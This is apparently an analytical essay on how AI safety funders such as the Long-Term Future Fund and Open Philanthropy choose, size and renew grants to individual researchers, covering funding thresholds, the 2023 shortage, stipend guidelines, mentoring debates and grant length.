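Zhang would have scored such an applicant higher for a longer record, clearer dedication or signs of unusual talent. Evidence of dishonesty or reckless behaviour would have lowered the score, as would rumours too minor to justify an investigation. The mentor's enthusiasm was not enough by itself. A mentor's enthusiasm had counted for more two years earlier, when Oliver Habryka decided to fund Aysajan Eziz's apprenticeship.

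A reader asked whether three people who each fell short could succeed by applying together. One manager doubted it, unless the group had better mentors or had shown that its members kept each other on track. The manager guessed that the fund, if anything, slightly favoured individuals.

Managers also compared applicants with a familiar kind of grantee. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues), a longer version of the 2024 report, explains a $40,680 grant to Gabriel Mukobi for nine months of a master's degree at Stanford. Some managers doubted his research plans and were unsure about funding master's degrees at all. The managers decided by comparing him with graduates of the MATS mentoring programme who were close to the funding threshold. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at choosing his own research direction. They also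 expected a university to provide more social support than independent research would, though possibly less mentoring in alignment.

### Applications that narrowly failed

In November 2023 the fund published ten more fictional applications, each based on one to three real ones that it had just turned down for lack of money. They included:

- $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research by someone with several well-received posts
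- $100,000 for 16 months to finish a PhD on topics closer to alignment than the original thesis
- $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years' experience to spend six months moving into safety research, on half the previous salary
- $50,000 for nine months of work on lie detectors for language models, by an earlier grantee with two workshop papers
- $25,000 to continue a project on a chess-playing language model, for which an earlier LTFF grant had produced a dataset and some first analysis.

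Two of these people had already received LTFF grants and produced work. The fund described the lie-detector researcher's earlier grant as fairly successful but outside the top 5% of the previous year's results, so good results from a first grant did not guarantee a second at that threshold.

The fund told a reader that it fairly regularly offered applicants less than they wanted in order to make a borderline grant worthwhile, but that many had other options that made even a 20% cut unattractive. It also said that applications just above the threshold looked much like those just below it. When the threshold fell, Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the November list as grants the fund would now narrowly accept. Some people who were turned down in autumn 2023 would therefore have received money a few months later with the same applications.

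The Long-Term Future Fund published the latest of these lists in November 2024. It mixes narrow acceptances with narrow rejections without labelling them, which one reader complained made it less useful. The list includes $60,000 for six months of independent research on deception in language models, $175,000 for three years of a PhD, and $6,000 for someone with an industry job to do interpretability research at weekends.

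The independent researcher on this list had published at major machine learning venues and built a volunteer programme from 20 people to more than 150, a much stronger record than Zhang's typical borderline graduate had in 2023. Applicants may have improved, or the fund may have come to expect more for the same score, but the two lists are too short and fictionalised to show which.

### Why the shortage hit newcomers hardest

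Zhang and Parikh (2023) wrote in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the LTFF wanted to give away $1 million a month at the 2.5 threshold. Including its share of running costs, it needed $6.2 million for six months. It expected about $700,000 in donations, which Open Philanthropy's matching would turn into $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. They blamed the shortage mostly on FTX's collapse, which had left many other organisations looking for money too, and partly on the fall in technology shares and cryptocurrencies.

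Meanwhile, the fund put on hold the lowest-scoring 40% or so of the applications that had passed its threshold. At least one applicant had heard nothing for about four months, despite sending two emails, and received an apology. By mid-September, donors had given about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, and Zhang thought the worst of the shortage was over for the next six months.

*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a July 2023 essay by a researcher on an LTFF grant, explains why a funding shortage is especially bad for upskilling grants. According to the essay, funders previously had more money than promising people to give it to, so the hard part was turning spare money into new researchers. By mid-2023 they had more promising applicants than they could fund, and the essay concludes that grants for upskilling, recruiting and training junior people therefore made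 much less sense. The author was not a grantmaker and was passing on what grantmakers had said in conversation.

The reasoning is sound but limited. An upskilling grant is useful only if someone later employs or funds the recipient, so training another researcher is worth less when trained researchers are already going without money. The scoring system added to the effect, because newcomers with little track record tended to score close to the threshold and were the first to fall below it when it rose.

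They also faced more competition. One commenter on the essay thought FTX's generous funding had drawn many people into the field shortly before the money disappeared. Habryka said many MATS participants were applying to the LTFF to continue research they had begun in the programme, and that their applications were better than usual. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund a third to a half of the safety projects he had looked at, far more than the fund could afford.

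The LTFF has not published the number of grants of each type, so the drop in upskilling grants has to be inferred. Some small upskilling grants would still have been funded even in a severe shortage. For example, the $1 million group in the August 2023 post included $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety.

*A Qualitative Case for LTFF* reported that by December 2024 the fund was making fewer grants to people at the start of their careers and more to people who were in mid-career or already had some training, such as MATS graduates. The essay attributed this to MATS and BlueDot now training beginners and to employers becoming willing to hire junior researchers earlier, rather than to money. The funding shortage may have started the shift, but these alternatives gave the fund a reason to continue it once donations recovered.

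### Average grant size

The Long-Term Future Fund's published totals give a rough idea of grant size. In May 2021 the fund reported 27 grants averaging about $61,000. *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gives totals for late 2021 that work out to almost exactly the same average. By 2023–24 the average was about $38,000.

| Period or report | Grants | Average | Source of totals |
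|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | about $38,000 | Bergal |
| May 2021 | 27 | about $61,000 | Long-Term Future Fund |
| July 2021 | 18 | about $55,000 | Bergal and colleagues |
| August to December 2021 | 34 | about $61,000 | Bergal and colleagues |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | about $37,000 | Bergal and colleagues |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | about $38,000 | Zhang and colleagues |

The shortage probably didn't cause the fall, because the average was already about $38,000 in 2020 and about $37,000 in a period that began ten months before FTX collapsed. The 2021 average was unusually high. Bergal (2021), in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, expected that spring's round to cost more per applicant because several people had asked for larger sums. Without Amon Elders's $250,000 PhD grant, the May 2021 average drops to about $54,000.

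These averages are a poor guide to what one researcher receives, because they combine grants to individuals and organisations for work lasting from a few weeks to several years. The totals for 2022 and early 2023 include $316,000 for the MATS programme and $1,200 for 40 hours of work on a paper. A grant to one person may also cover more than their pay. Robert Miles received $121,575 to make videos about AI safety, of which $71,000 was his stipend.

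A few large grants also pull the average well above the typical grant. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* counted 135 LTFF grants for AI safety in 2022, with an average of $38,000 and a median of $19,000. At Open Philanthropy the median was $239,000 and the average about $1.3 million, which reflects how much of its money goes to organisations.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each. Some projects received more than one grant, so the average for the 201 projects was higher, at about $25,000. BlueDot's career transition grants average about $63,000. The LTFF's successor typically makes grants of between $10,000 and $150,000, and rarely more than $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

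### How managers set a stipend

The best guide to individual pay is an appendix to the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, which Parikh wrote at the request of the fund's lawyers. The manager first estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to work. If the requested amount was close to 70% of that salary, the fund paid it in full. If the two were far apart, the manager considered adjusting the amount, based partly on the applicant's record, and the chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the result.

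For a job that pays $150,000, for example, the guideline gives $105,000. An applicant who asked for $100,000 would probably get it, while one who asked for $160,000 could expect to get less. Someone who asked for $60,000 might well get only that, because managers were more willing to lower a request than to raise one.

The guideline depends heavily on where people live. In March 2023 the fund gave Rusheb Shah $50,000 for six months of learning technical safety research. In April it gave Iván Godoy, who planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires, $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research. The difference may also reflect what each asked for.

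Parikh defended stipends that look high for a charity, arguing that many grantees could work for large technology or finance companies, and that some could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. A grant also comes without health insurance, an office or much security. Habryka, explaining Alexander Turner's one-year grant of $220,000, called the 30% discount a compromise. Stipends had to be high enough to keep talented people from going into industry, but not so high that they attracted people who hoped for an easy income with little supervision.

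Habryka also thought that self-employed people should generally receive 20% to 40% more than employees to cover costs an employer would normally pay. Adding this to 70% of an industry salary gives 84% to 98% of that salary, which removes much of the apparent discount, though the extra money goes towards insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

One reader asked why the LTFF used industry pay as its benchmark when so many grantees were doing academic work. Another replied that professors are also rewarded with prestige and tenure, which the fund cannot offer. That is a fair answer for established researchers, but it is less convincing for people who would otherwise be living on a PhD stipend.

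In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, the fund estimated that $1 million buys about ten person-years of work, at roughly $100,000 each. If half the money went to training and career transitions and half to established researchers, it would support five to ten people in the first group and two to five in the second. That is $50,000 to $100,000 per person in the first group and $100,000 to $250,000 per person in the second.

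The estimate does not fit easily with the 70% guideline. The same essay says that many grantees could earn $200,000 to $500,000 or more in software engineering, and 70% of even the lower figure is $140,000. A typical stipend of $100,000 suggests that many people ask for less than the guideline allows. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reports that grantmakers had often said people ask for too little, but warns that asking for less might now improve an applicant's chances.

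### Whether larger grants produce better research

None of these funders has published a comparison showing that larger grants lead to better research. Some small grants have been useful. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 for computing time, and his first technical safety project became a published paper and a test of how well models follow instructions in unfamiliar situations. But the grant paid only for computing, so it isn't evidence of how much a researcher needs to live on.

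A simple comparison of large and small grants would be misleading because the LTFF paid more to people with higher earning potential and, in some cases, better track records. If those people produced better research, the larger grants might not be the reason.

The fund could run a better test with its own records. It sometimes offered less than an applicant had requested, so it could compare people who accepted less than they requested with similar people who received the full amount. It could also use the changes in its threshold to study what difference getting a grant makes at all. An applicant who scored 2.2 was funded or refused depending on the month, and the fund could look up what both groups did next.

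Without such evidence, funders have to choose between raising pay and supporting more researchers. For one year, $1 million supports ten researchers at $100,000 each or 14 at $70,000. In 2023, Habryka had not made up his mind but was considering cutting stipends substantially so that the field could better withstand a sudden loss of money, even though some talented people would leave.

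## Fund managers' general statements on supervision

In *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!*, Jonas Vollmer (2021), then head of EA Funds, announced that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was taking applications all year round. The post also invited the public to suggest people worth funding, because great grants were hard to find. A commenter, xccf, replied that funders might only be short of grants they liked. According to xccf, the LTFF's managers had repeatedly said they were sceptical of independent researchers, yet an outside review of a small number of the fund's grants had found that independent researchers did better than organisations.

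One of the managers rejected this description, which was based on Adam Gleave's comment in his write-up on Adam Shimi that he applied a high bar to long-term independent research. The manager knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers and expected "many really great things" to come of such work. But the manager also thought independent research was "a pretty big trap" for some people that would waste their abilities and might make them miserable, so a funder had to think carefully about each case.

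Vollmer also thought the description was wrong. He believed, but was not sure, that the LTFF's highest-rated grant ever was for independent research. He thought the managers meant that working alone is very hard, psychologically and intellectually, and that they did not want to pay someone to work alone if that person might do much better in an organisation.

Vollmer did not name the grant. John Wentworth's is an obvious candidate, since four of the six managers had given it the top score in the May 2021 round. Whichever grant it was, the rating shows that the managers did not dislike independent research as such. But it reflects what they expected when they made the decision, so it cannot settle xccf's complaint that their preferences might be a poor guide to results. The manager who wrote of a trap gave no cases or figures, so that claim is also hard to check.

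### Whether graduate school is the greater risk

In the EA Funds thread, xccf argued that all the manager's concerns about independent research applied even more to graduate school, which takes five to ten times as long. The manager was more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research. xccf asked why the fund then paid graduate students just to advance their careers, when they weren't even working directly on the long-term future. Gleave's $41,869 grant to an Oxford student fits that description. Such grants suggested to xccf that the fund saw graduate school as the default path. xccf argued that if graduate school carried five to ten times the risk, the fund should be five to ten times as reluctant to pay for it.

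The manager replied that risk does not grow in proportion to time, because many people leave a PhD that does not suit them. Someone who takes a year to discover that research is a bad fit loses about a year, whether the programme was due to last one year or five. xccf accepted this. The manager also thought the LTFF funded far fewer people to attend graduate school than to do independent research, but had not counted.

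Leaving a PhD can still have serious downsides. In a separate forum discussion, one participant who knew dozens of people with experience of PhD programmes said that many strongly regretted it. This participant also quoted a survey in which 39% of graduate students had moderate to severe depression, compared with 6% of the general public. A second participant, who had talked to many people about career decisions, agreed and said that more than half of the PhDs they had heard of ended early, often after a period of serious depression.

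These figures do not show that independent research is safer, because nobody in either discussion had equivalent figures for people living on grants, who may have less money, less certainty and fewer colleagues than a student. Apart from the survey, the evidence came from people the two participants knew or had heard about. The second participant was also more favourable about PhDs in machine learning, the subject closest to most alignment research, and had seen some work out fine, especially when students' work was close to their own goals.

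At a Long-Term Future Fund question-and-answer session in December 2020, Gleave said that the only successful ways he had seen of teaching research were forms of apprenticeship, such as PhDs, residencies at companies and work in an experienced team. So he thought most new people should do a PhD on any AI topic they could find a good mentor for, and move to more important problems afterwards. He said the field would take three to five years to benefit. Another participant agreed about AI but worried about philosophy, parts of economics and biology, where graduate school could be long, demoralising and sometimes harmful.

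xccf ended with a practical suggestion, that the fund should stress to independent researchers that they could stop at any time and return the remaining money. The manager thought the LTFF had done so a few times but would have had to check the records. An easy exit would help people who realise that working alone doesn't suit them. It would do less for someone who has drifted into unhelpful research without noticing, which is the danger Daniel Eth had described in his write-up on Tegan McCaslin.

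### Who can judge whether someone should work alone

Vollmer wants to keep some people out of independent work, which assumes that a funder can recognise them. xccf called this attitude paternalistic because applicants know much more than busy grantmakers about their own psychology, the nature of their research and how well they would fit particular organisations.

xccf argued that funders' and researchers' preferences can differ widely, citing a poll of scientists who had received Fast Grants, which were quick awards for Covid-19 research. Almost 80% said they would have made major changes to their research if funders had relaxed the limits on how they could use grants. Vollmer thought the poll had little bearing on EA Funds because it concerned the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research funder. He was right that the settings differ, since the LTFF already paid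 for things that a government agency would not. Its applicants therefore had less reason to disguise what they wanted to do.

The argument from self-knowledge is stronger but also has limits. Someone who has never worked alone for a year may not know how they will cope, and applicants have a financial reason to be optimistic. A manager has seen many more people try, and that experience would be valuable if the fund had followed what happened to them. But according to the Long-Term Future Fund, in 2020 it looked back at past grants only informally and concentrated on those that had been controversial or had turned out especially well or badly. Ordinary grants, which would show how the typical independent researcher fares, received the least attention.

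xccf also warned that grantmakers rarely hear honest disagreement, because people who want money defer to them. A former grantmaker had told xccf that he kept falling into the habit of assuming he must know best, even after he had noticed it. An applicant who hears from a fund manager that they would be better off in an organisation may therefore give the advice more weight than it deserves.

### What an organisation provides

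The managers had already disagreed about long-term independent work in the December 2020 session. Gleave thought it was hard for people to do great work independently. He was open to funding it but wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. He said some colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund people outside them.

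Linda Linsefors, a commenter who was trying to build looser networks of researchers, objected that there were not enough jobs. She said entry-level posts in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence of whether the person would have done well. Asya Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave also largely agreed, saying he had often seen AI PhD programmes reject extremely talented people who he was sure would have received an offer a few years earlier.

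Gleave suggested "bridge" funding for people who were not quite strong enough for a job yet but probably would be within a few years. He pointed out that employers have good reasons to avoid risky hires, since firing people damages morale and a trial period takes up supervisors' time. A grant lets these people build a portfolio that makes the next employer's decision easier. This is a reason to pay people to work alone for a while even if, as Gleave believed, they would learn more in an organisation.

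Jobs were scarce partly because there were too few mentors. Gleave guessed that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while still giving new staff adequate mentoring. More applicants would let these organisations choose better candidates but wouldn't increase the number they hired. He thought freeing senior researchers from other duties might at most double the growth rate.

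Gleave expected the organisations' growth to overtake the supply of new people in three to seven years, between late 2023 and late 2027, and the LTFF's share of grants to individuals to fall eventually. In December 2024 the fund reported that employers were hiring junior researchers earlier and that it was making fewer grants to beginners, which fits the forecast fairly well. The growth of training programmes such as MATS, which Gleave did not mention, also contributed.

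Linsefors claimed that the founders of the existing safety organisations had already proved that people could manage without mentors, since they had none in the field themselves. She described an organisation as a "crystalized collaboration" of people who had once worked independently. But her examples are people who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried at the same time and gave up. Her remark about PhD students is more persuasive. A student who is the only person in a department working on AI safety is in some ways an independent researcher too, and may have a supervisor who cannot judge the work.

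Gleave said he would be more enthusiastic about long-term independent research if he saw flourishing communities of independent researchers. He thought online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helped, but he still considered working alone much worse than having a job, especially for anyone who might later want a conventional career.

Oliver Habryka was more optimistic and thought much of the intellectual work on the long-term future suited individuals or small teams, because the forums let people contribute without a whole organisation around them. Asked what he would do with $1 billion, he offered what he called "really random guesses", including paying researchers who worked mainly on the forums and building a system of peer evaluation to keep them accountable. He guessed that this, along with expanding the forums, might cost $100 million over ten years.

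A group of applicants does not automatically provide that kind of accountability. In 2023, an LTFF manager wanted proof of it, or better mentors, before favouring a joint application.

Having an employer does not guarantee supervision either. In the 2020 session, Gavin Taylor, a board member of the virtual research institute IGDORE, said that such institutes can receive academic grants on a researcher's behalf and act as the formal employer, which may help with healthcare or welfare benefits. The researcher still works independently. Another participant, Steven Byrnes, had compared costs for his own project in the United States and found that he would probably lose money this way, even before the institute's fees.

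### Funding people with "no questions asked"

In 2024, a commenter on a report about the hiring needs of technical AI safety teams made a more radical proposal. Funders would support capable young people for about three years, with no fixed plan and little evaluation. The commenter thought existing research was mostly failing to address the central problems of alignment, and wanted these people to find new approaches to them.

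A Manifund regrantor thought this sounded much like an exploratory PhD and offered to consider applications for one. A student with a relaxed supervisor has three to five years of secure funding, which is enough time to try two or more ambitious ideas. Supervisors also have a reason to help, because their students' success reflects well on them.

The commenter replied that this would work only for someone who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including the supervisor. Professors have an incentive to promise freedom to win funding for their students. The commenter also criticised an AI safety PhD fellowship for asking applicants for a technical specification of their research, when the point was to pay for ideas that nobody could specify yet.

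A second critic agreed that the pressure to publish pushes students towards small results and away from the underlying problem. This critic could recommend three or four professors from a published list of academics interested in AI safety, provided they agreed beforehand to exploratory aims and required little or no publication. The first critic, who knew something about roughly a dozen people on the list, guessed that only one or two would support such a student. Both critics gave their impressions of the professors, but neither reported what the professors' students had experienced.

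The regrantor wrote that, even with far more money to give away, it was "not immediately clear" that stipends of one to three years with no questions asked were the right choice, because young researchers might lack good mentors, useful feedback on their ideas, practical support or access to the most advanced AI models. The regrantor did not cite any grants that had failed for these reasons.

Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides wanting different things from the grant. If a funder wants steady progress on problems that experienced researchers already understand, a mentor can save a newcomer a lot of time. The second critic accepted that PhD funding made more sense for that purpose. If the funder wants an approach that no experienced researcher has thought of, a mentor may steer the newcomer back towards familiar work. But the newcomer still has to find out whether a new idea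 is good, and the critics did not explain who would judge that during the three years.

### A high bar or a different kind of bar

In a similar dispute on LessWrong, one person said that grantmakers should "let the money flow". This person argued that thousands of talented young safety researchers had decent ideas but could not prove their ability, and that they would be ten times less productive in a large non-profit. A respondent who had benefited from early-career funding disagreed, arguing that funders had already tried this many times and that it had not yet produced research that changed the field. The respondent considered this only a small reason to doubt the approach, since nobody had expected a high success rate, but said a somewhat higher bar for funding now seemed right.

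The respondent had no statistics, but believed there had been many such grants after meeting a lot of people who had received them, especially from the LTFF. The respondent had also taken part in MATS, where many participants received money to continue their research afterwards, and thought relatively little had come of it. This view is based on first-hand experience of one group of grantees. The respondent did not measure their output or compare them with people who had taken jobs.

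Another commenter thought the earlier grants were a poor test because they were too short and required results too soon, and proposed at least two years of support with fewer required outputs. Experienced alignment researchers, rather than grantmakers, would choose the recipients, based on how each person's thinking developed over at least a year of occasional mentoring. They would value useful criticism as much as constructive ideas.

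In one version of the proposal, each established researcher would have five tokens, and each token would pay for one person for two years, no questions asked. At the LTFF's typical stipend of $100,000 a year, five tokens would cost $1 million, nearly as much as the LTFF's public grants for the whole of 2025, so a budget of that size could fund the choices of only a few established researchers. The proposal's author also thought alignment research was mostly a waste, because the problem was too hard to solve directly and the money would be better spent on delaying advanced AI.

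Under this plan, a person receives money with "no questions asked" after a senior researcher has observed their thinking for a year, so most of the supervision comes before the grant. This would remove the pressure to produce quick results, but people who do not know a senior researcher would find it hard to qualify.

The respondent liked the plan but worried about telling newcomers to look for entirely new ideas, having spent too long doing that while misunderstanding the main constraints any solution must satisfy. The respondent thought new researchers should first study earlier theoretical work and move away from it once they understood the constraints. The other commenter thought it mattered more that people kept asking why a question was worth investigating, since many who study the earlier work miss its most important lessons. Neither had tested their advice on a group of new researchers,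 but the respondent's lost time is an example of what an experienced mentor might have prevented.

### How little time the managers had

The LTFF could not have supplied this mentoring itself. In 2020 Gleave said that the fund lacked the capacity to engage more actively with its grantees. He wanted to do so for around 10% of applications, mainly those from organisations that depended heavily on the fund. Grantees had to submit progress reports on how they had spent the money, but a report on spending gives little guidance on research.

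By 2023 the fund had many more grantees, and its managers had, if anything, less time. According to Bergal, most worked three to ten hours a week, and perhaps less by the time she wrote. The fund asked for at least five hours, but in practice managers worked less. EA Funds had only one full-time employee. Bergal said the fund's culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", in which managers seldom discussed applications with each other.

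The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, or about 17 a week. Eight managers working five hours a week each would have had 40 hours between them, which is on average less than two and a half hours to read each application, check references, discuss it and make a decision.

If we also assume that each of that year's 263 grants lasted six months, about 130 would have been running at any time. Meeting each recipient for an hour a week, as Evan Hubinger did with Shimi, would have taken more than three times the hours those eight managers had for all their work. Bergal's account does not discuss mentoring, but figures like these suggest that somebody else had to provide it.

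In 2020 Habryka presented the managers' wide networks as an advantage because they let the managers quickly gather references on people with no established record. Looking back in 2023, Rebecca Kagan considered the reliance on networks a weakness. She wrote that the LTFF found it easy to fund people from the effective altruism and rationalist communities but was much less likely to notice promising candidates from outside them. She thought the managers' lack of time made this common problem particularly severe.

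Kagan's account also complicates the 2021 argument about whether the fund was sceptical of individuals. New organisations with large budgets take a long time to evaluate, so busy managers were more likely to fund individuals. The many grants to independent researchers may therefore reflect the managers' workload as well as their confidence in independent research.

Because fund managers rely on networks, a mentor is also more valuable to an applicant. A well-known researcher can supervise the work and vouch for the applicant to a manager who has only a couple of hours to decide. Applicants from outside the community may lack both the guidance and the reference. If mentored grantees later do better, this could be partly because managers had better information about them when deciding whether to fund them.

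Kagan, Bergal and Caleb Parikh agreed that the system was overstretched, but disagreed on whether less experienced staff would reduce or increase the strain. Kagan wanted the fund to hire managers with more time and less expertise, and to give them more training and support. Bergal was doubtful because evaluators she considered weaker had sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought very good, or had missed a serious drawback, so she felt she had to read the applications herself. Parikh had also become less keen on hiring people close to the fund's minimum standard, though he was keener on creating junior positions with proper management.

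### Rounds, regular contact and steering

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) went back to fixed grant rounds in early 2025 (*Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round*, 2025). Bergal had suggested this as one possible remedy in 2023. Rounds let part-time managers plan for a short busy period and compare applications, but they do not give managers more time to help grantees afterwards. The fund's successor has a full-time head, which is closer to what Kagan had recommended.

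BlueDot's weekly updates and regular conversations involve the funder more during the grant. Through them, BlueDot could notice that a grantee is stuck or has lost direction much earlier than it would from a final report. How far they can replace a research mentor depends on how well the grantee's contact at BlueDot knows the subject.

More contact also gives the funder more influence over the work. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, an essay online by April 2026, describes several ways to steer a project. A funder can make a change of direction a condition of the grant, make its preferences clear, or offer advice as an expert. According to the essay, steering is sometimes worth doing, but it takes work and can do harm if the funder is wrong or if grantees defer more than the funder wanted, especially if they have misunderstood the funder's view.

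## Grant length and renewal: programme terms and grantees' accounts

Open Philanthropy's programme for individuals was open to people at any career stage and in any country who wanted a career that might reduce global catastrophic risks. It funded study, internships, career exploration, postdoctoral posts and professional certificates. Applicants who already had funding could qualify if it came with serious restrictions, such as teaching duties during a PhD.

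Open Philanthropy gave ten examples of people it might fund, six of whom had plans of a fixed length. Two plans were for three months, one was for four, two were for six, and the longest was a professor's one-year sabbatical. None of the ten people wanted to live on grants as an independent researcher.

Coefficient Giving kept these terms almost unchanged after changing its name, although it halved the length of the written proposal. BlueDot Impact's takeover of the programme in September 2026 changes them more. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India, and it expects recipients to have no other job, even part-time. PhD students used to receive some of the programme's longest grants, but BlueDot rarely pays for degrees, so most of them will now have to look for funding elsewhere.

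Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* lists about $1.77 million in scholarships awarded in February 2021 and about $4.83 million in February 2022, with each sum covering two years. These sums were small for Open Philanthropy. The team responsible for the programme committed about $60 million in total in 2021, and that year's scholarships were about 3% of that.

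Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gives a later total of $7.49 million for 2022 to 2025. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. That total may include the 2022 scholarships, so adding the figures together could count some grants twice. None of the entries gives the number of recipients, so readers cannot calculate even a rough average per recipient.

### Stopping early

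xccf had suggested in 2021 that funders remind independent researchers they could stop at any time and return the remaining money. Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines* make this the normal arrangement. A recipient who takes a full-time job, or gives up the planned work, returns a share of the money in proportion to the time left. Someone who joins a paid training programme or takes a temporary job can pause the grant instead, usually for up to six months in total.

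When a recipient takes part-time work, Open Philanthropy adds a week to the grant period for every 40 hours worked. In the guidelines' example, a person has $30,000 for six months of full-time study and takes a 20-hour-a-week job for the last two months. The job takes up half of their working time, so they do only one month's worth of study in those two months. They can either study for a seventh month on the same $30,000 or return $5,000, which is one month's funding.

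These rules make it easy to leave for a job, but they give little help to someone who reaches the end of the grant without one. Pausing a grant moves its end date without adding money. A student who needs more money to finish a degree has to make a separate request, which Open Philanthropy may refuse. Recipients also cannot normally take a second grant for the same purpose over the same months, so they cannot save money that way.

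### Whether people find work within a year

An Open Philanthropy staff member mentioned the programme in the LessWrong discussion where someone had urged grantmakers to "let the money flow". Oliver Habryka replied that he would mostly advise people against a large career change that depended on this funding. He thought such changes usually take longer than a year, and that a second year's money might depend on whether the person's work suited the funder's politics or reputation. He suggested negotiating a grant of two to three years, or finding another funder to cover an extra year or two. He also said he would largely discount informal promises of future grants from Open Philanthropy and most other funders.

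The staff member answered that the grants are one-off by default and that most recipients seem to know this. The programme's name includes "transition", most people do not reapply, and staff sometimes tell independent researchers that renewal is unlikely. Most grants last less than a year, with PhDs as the main exception. The staff member guessed that most recipients find paid positions in under a year.

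Short grants are reasonable on these terms. A person who knows from the start that the money will stop after six months can save some of it and start applying for jobs before it runs out. If the person turns out to dislike the work, a short grant also leaves more money for somebody else to try it.

Claire, who led the team behind the programme, had given another reason for this kind of support in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). She thought capable people's time had become scarcer than money. Short-term support for individuals tended to do less good per dollar than many of the team's other grants, but she thought it could do more per hour of work by grantmakers and grantees. A scholarship pays a person directly, whereas a grant to a careers charity also uses its advisers' time.

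Claire was writing before FTX collapsed, when the team expected to keep increasing its spending. Her argument also supports simple grants better than short ones. If staff time is scarce and money is plentiful, one two-year grant is better than four six-month grants to the same person because it takes less staff time to run. Short grants save staff time only if most people never need another, which depends on how quickly they find work.

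The staff member's estimate was a guess, and Open Philanthropy published no count to support it. The low number of repeat applications is weak evidence, because grantees may have found jobs, given up, or believed the staff who told them not to expect a renewal.

The four past recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles are all successes, so they cannot show how often people find work. They do show how much the time needed can vary:

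- Bryce Cai received three to six months of support to move into technical AI safety. He changed his plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity group, offered him an internship, and he now works there full-time.
- Robi Rahman had four months for part-time study and internships, and later worked as a data scientist at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.
- Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft for a summer of study and a master's degree. She then did an internship before joining the UK's AI Security Institute.
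- Cecil Abungu spent a year moving from constitutional law to AI governance and then received a second grant for a PhD at Cambridge.

The first two had short grants of the kind the staff member described. The other two needed more than a year of study or research, and one of them received a further grant. Cai estimated that he would have moved several months later without the money. His estimate is quite believable because it is a modest claim for a funder to choose for its own page.

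In a later reply, Habryka agreed that many grants could reasonably be short. He thought that counting on a job within a year was "not a crazy bet", because hiring might recover. But he still worried about which jobs people would take. Few organisations he respected had money at the time, and he thought people under financial pressure tended to end up at the large companies building advanced AI. A longer grant would give them time to decide what was worth working on.

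This objection is separate from the one about speed. If an AI company hires a recipient after eight months, that supports the staff member's guess, but Habryka might regard it as a loss. He also had reason to be unhappy with Open Philanthropy, which had stopped funding his organisation, Lightcone. Some well-informed people disputed parts of his wider account of whom Open Philanthropy would still fund, including someone at Redwood Research, one of the groups he had named.

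### Why the LTFF resisted three-month stipends

In 2023 a donor to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wanted shorter grants, not the longer ones Habryka wanted. The fund was short of money, and its stipends mostly lasted six to twelve months. One manager thought it plausible that $10,000 right away was worth as much to the fund as $14,000 three months later, because good applications were unusually plentiful and the manager expected larger donations towards the end of the year.

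The donor asked why the fund didn't pay half of each stipend immediately and hold another round in three months. The donor added that nothing on the fund's list of borderline grants looked likely to disappear in that time.

A manager replied with several objections, some from a list written by GPT-4. More frequent rounds would mean more paperwork for everyone, favour research with quick results, interrupt longer projects and make it hard for researchers to plan. The manager added that life on a 12-month grant was "already quite rough". A three-month system would push some people into universities or companies, and many of those who stayed would spend much of their time looking for jobs. Project leaders would struggle to hire anyone for three months, and the manager was not sure it was possible to fund a student for part of a semester.

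In the year to March 2023, splitting every grant in two, with a fresh decision in between, would have given the fund 263 more decisions to make, on top of the 878 applications. Grantees in some countries would also have lost money. According to a commenter in another forum discussion, Sweden exempts a stipend from tax only if the funder pays it as a lump sum.

The donor accepted that paying each researcher in full upfront was better for the researcher, but doubted that it was worth 40% of the fund's potential impact. The donor would rather support 14 researchers in instalments than ten of similar quality upfront.

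The manager pointed out that funding the four extra researchers depended on money nobody had promised. Suppose a fund has $600,000 and each researcher costs $60,000. It can pay ten people in full, or it can start 14 with $30,000 each, which costs $420,000 and leaves $180,000. The second instalments cost another $420,000, so the fund needs $240,000 in new donations. If no donations arrive, it can continue to pay only six people, and the other eight have to stop halfway. The fund would then have paid for the same number of months of research as if it had funded ten people in full.

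Paying in instalments therefore depends on future donations, and the researchers bear most of the risk. A fund can remove that risk by setting aside the second payment, as the funders of Josh Jacobson's project effectively did, but that leaves no money to support extra people. The manager asked donors who planned to give later to say so, because the fund could plan around a firm promise or perhaps borrow against it. Donations did recover that autumn, so the donor's plan might have worked, but the managers could not have known this when they decided.

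### Planning a career around yearly grants

Even a one-year grant is short for someone with a family or a mortgage. In 2022, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that a friend had suggested they become a full-time independent researcher. The user thought the idea sounded "somewhat insane", though tempting, and asked whether people really intended to live on grants for the rest of their careers.

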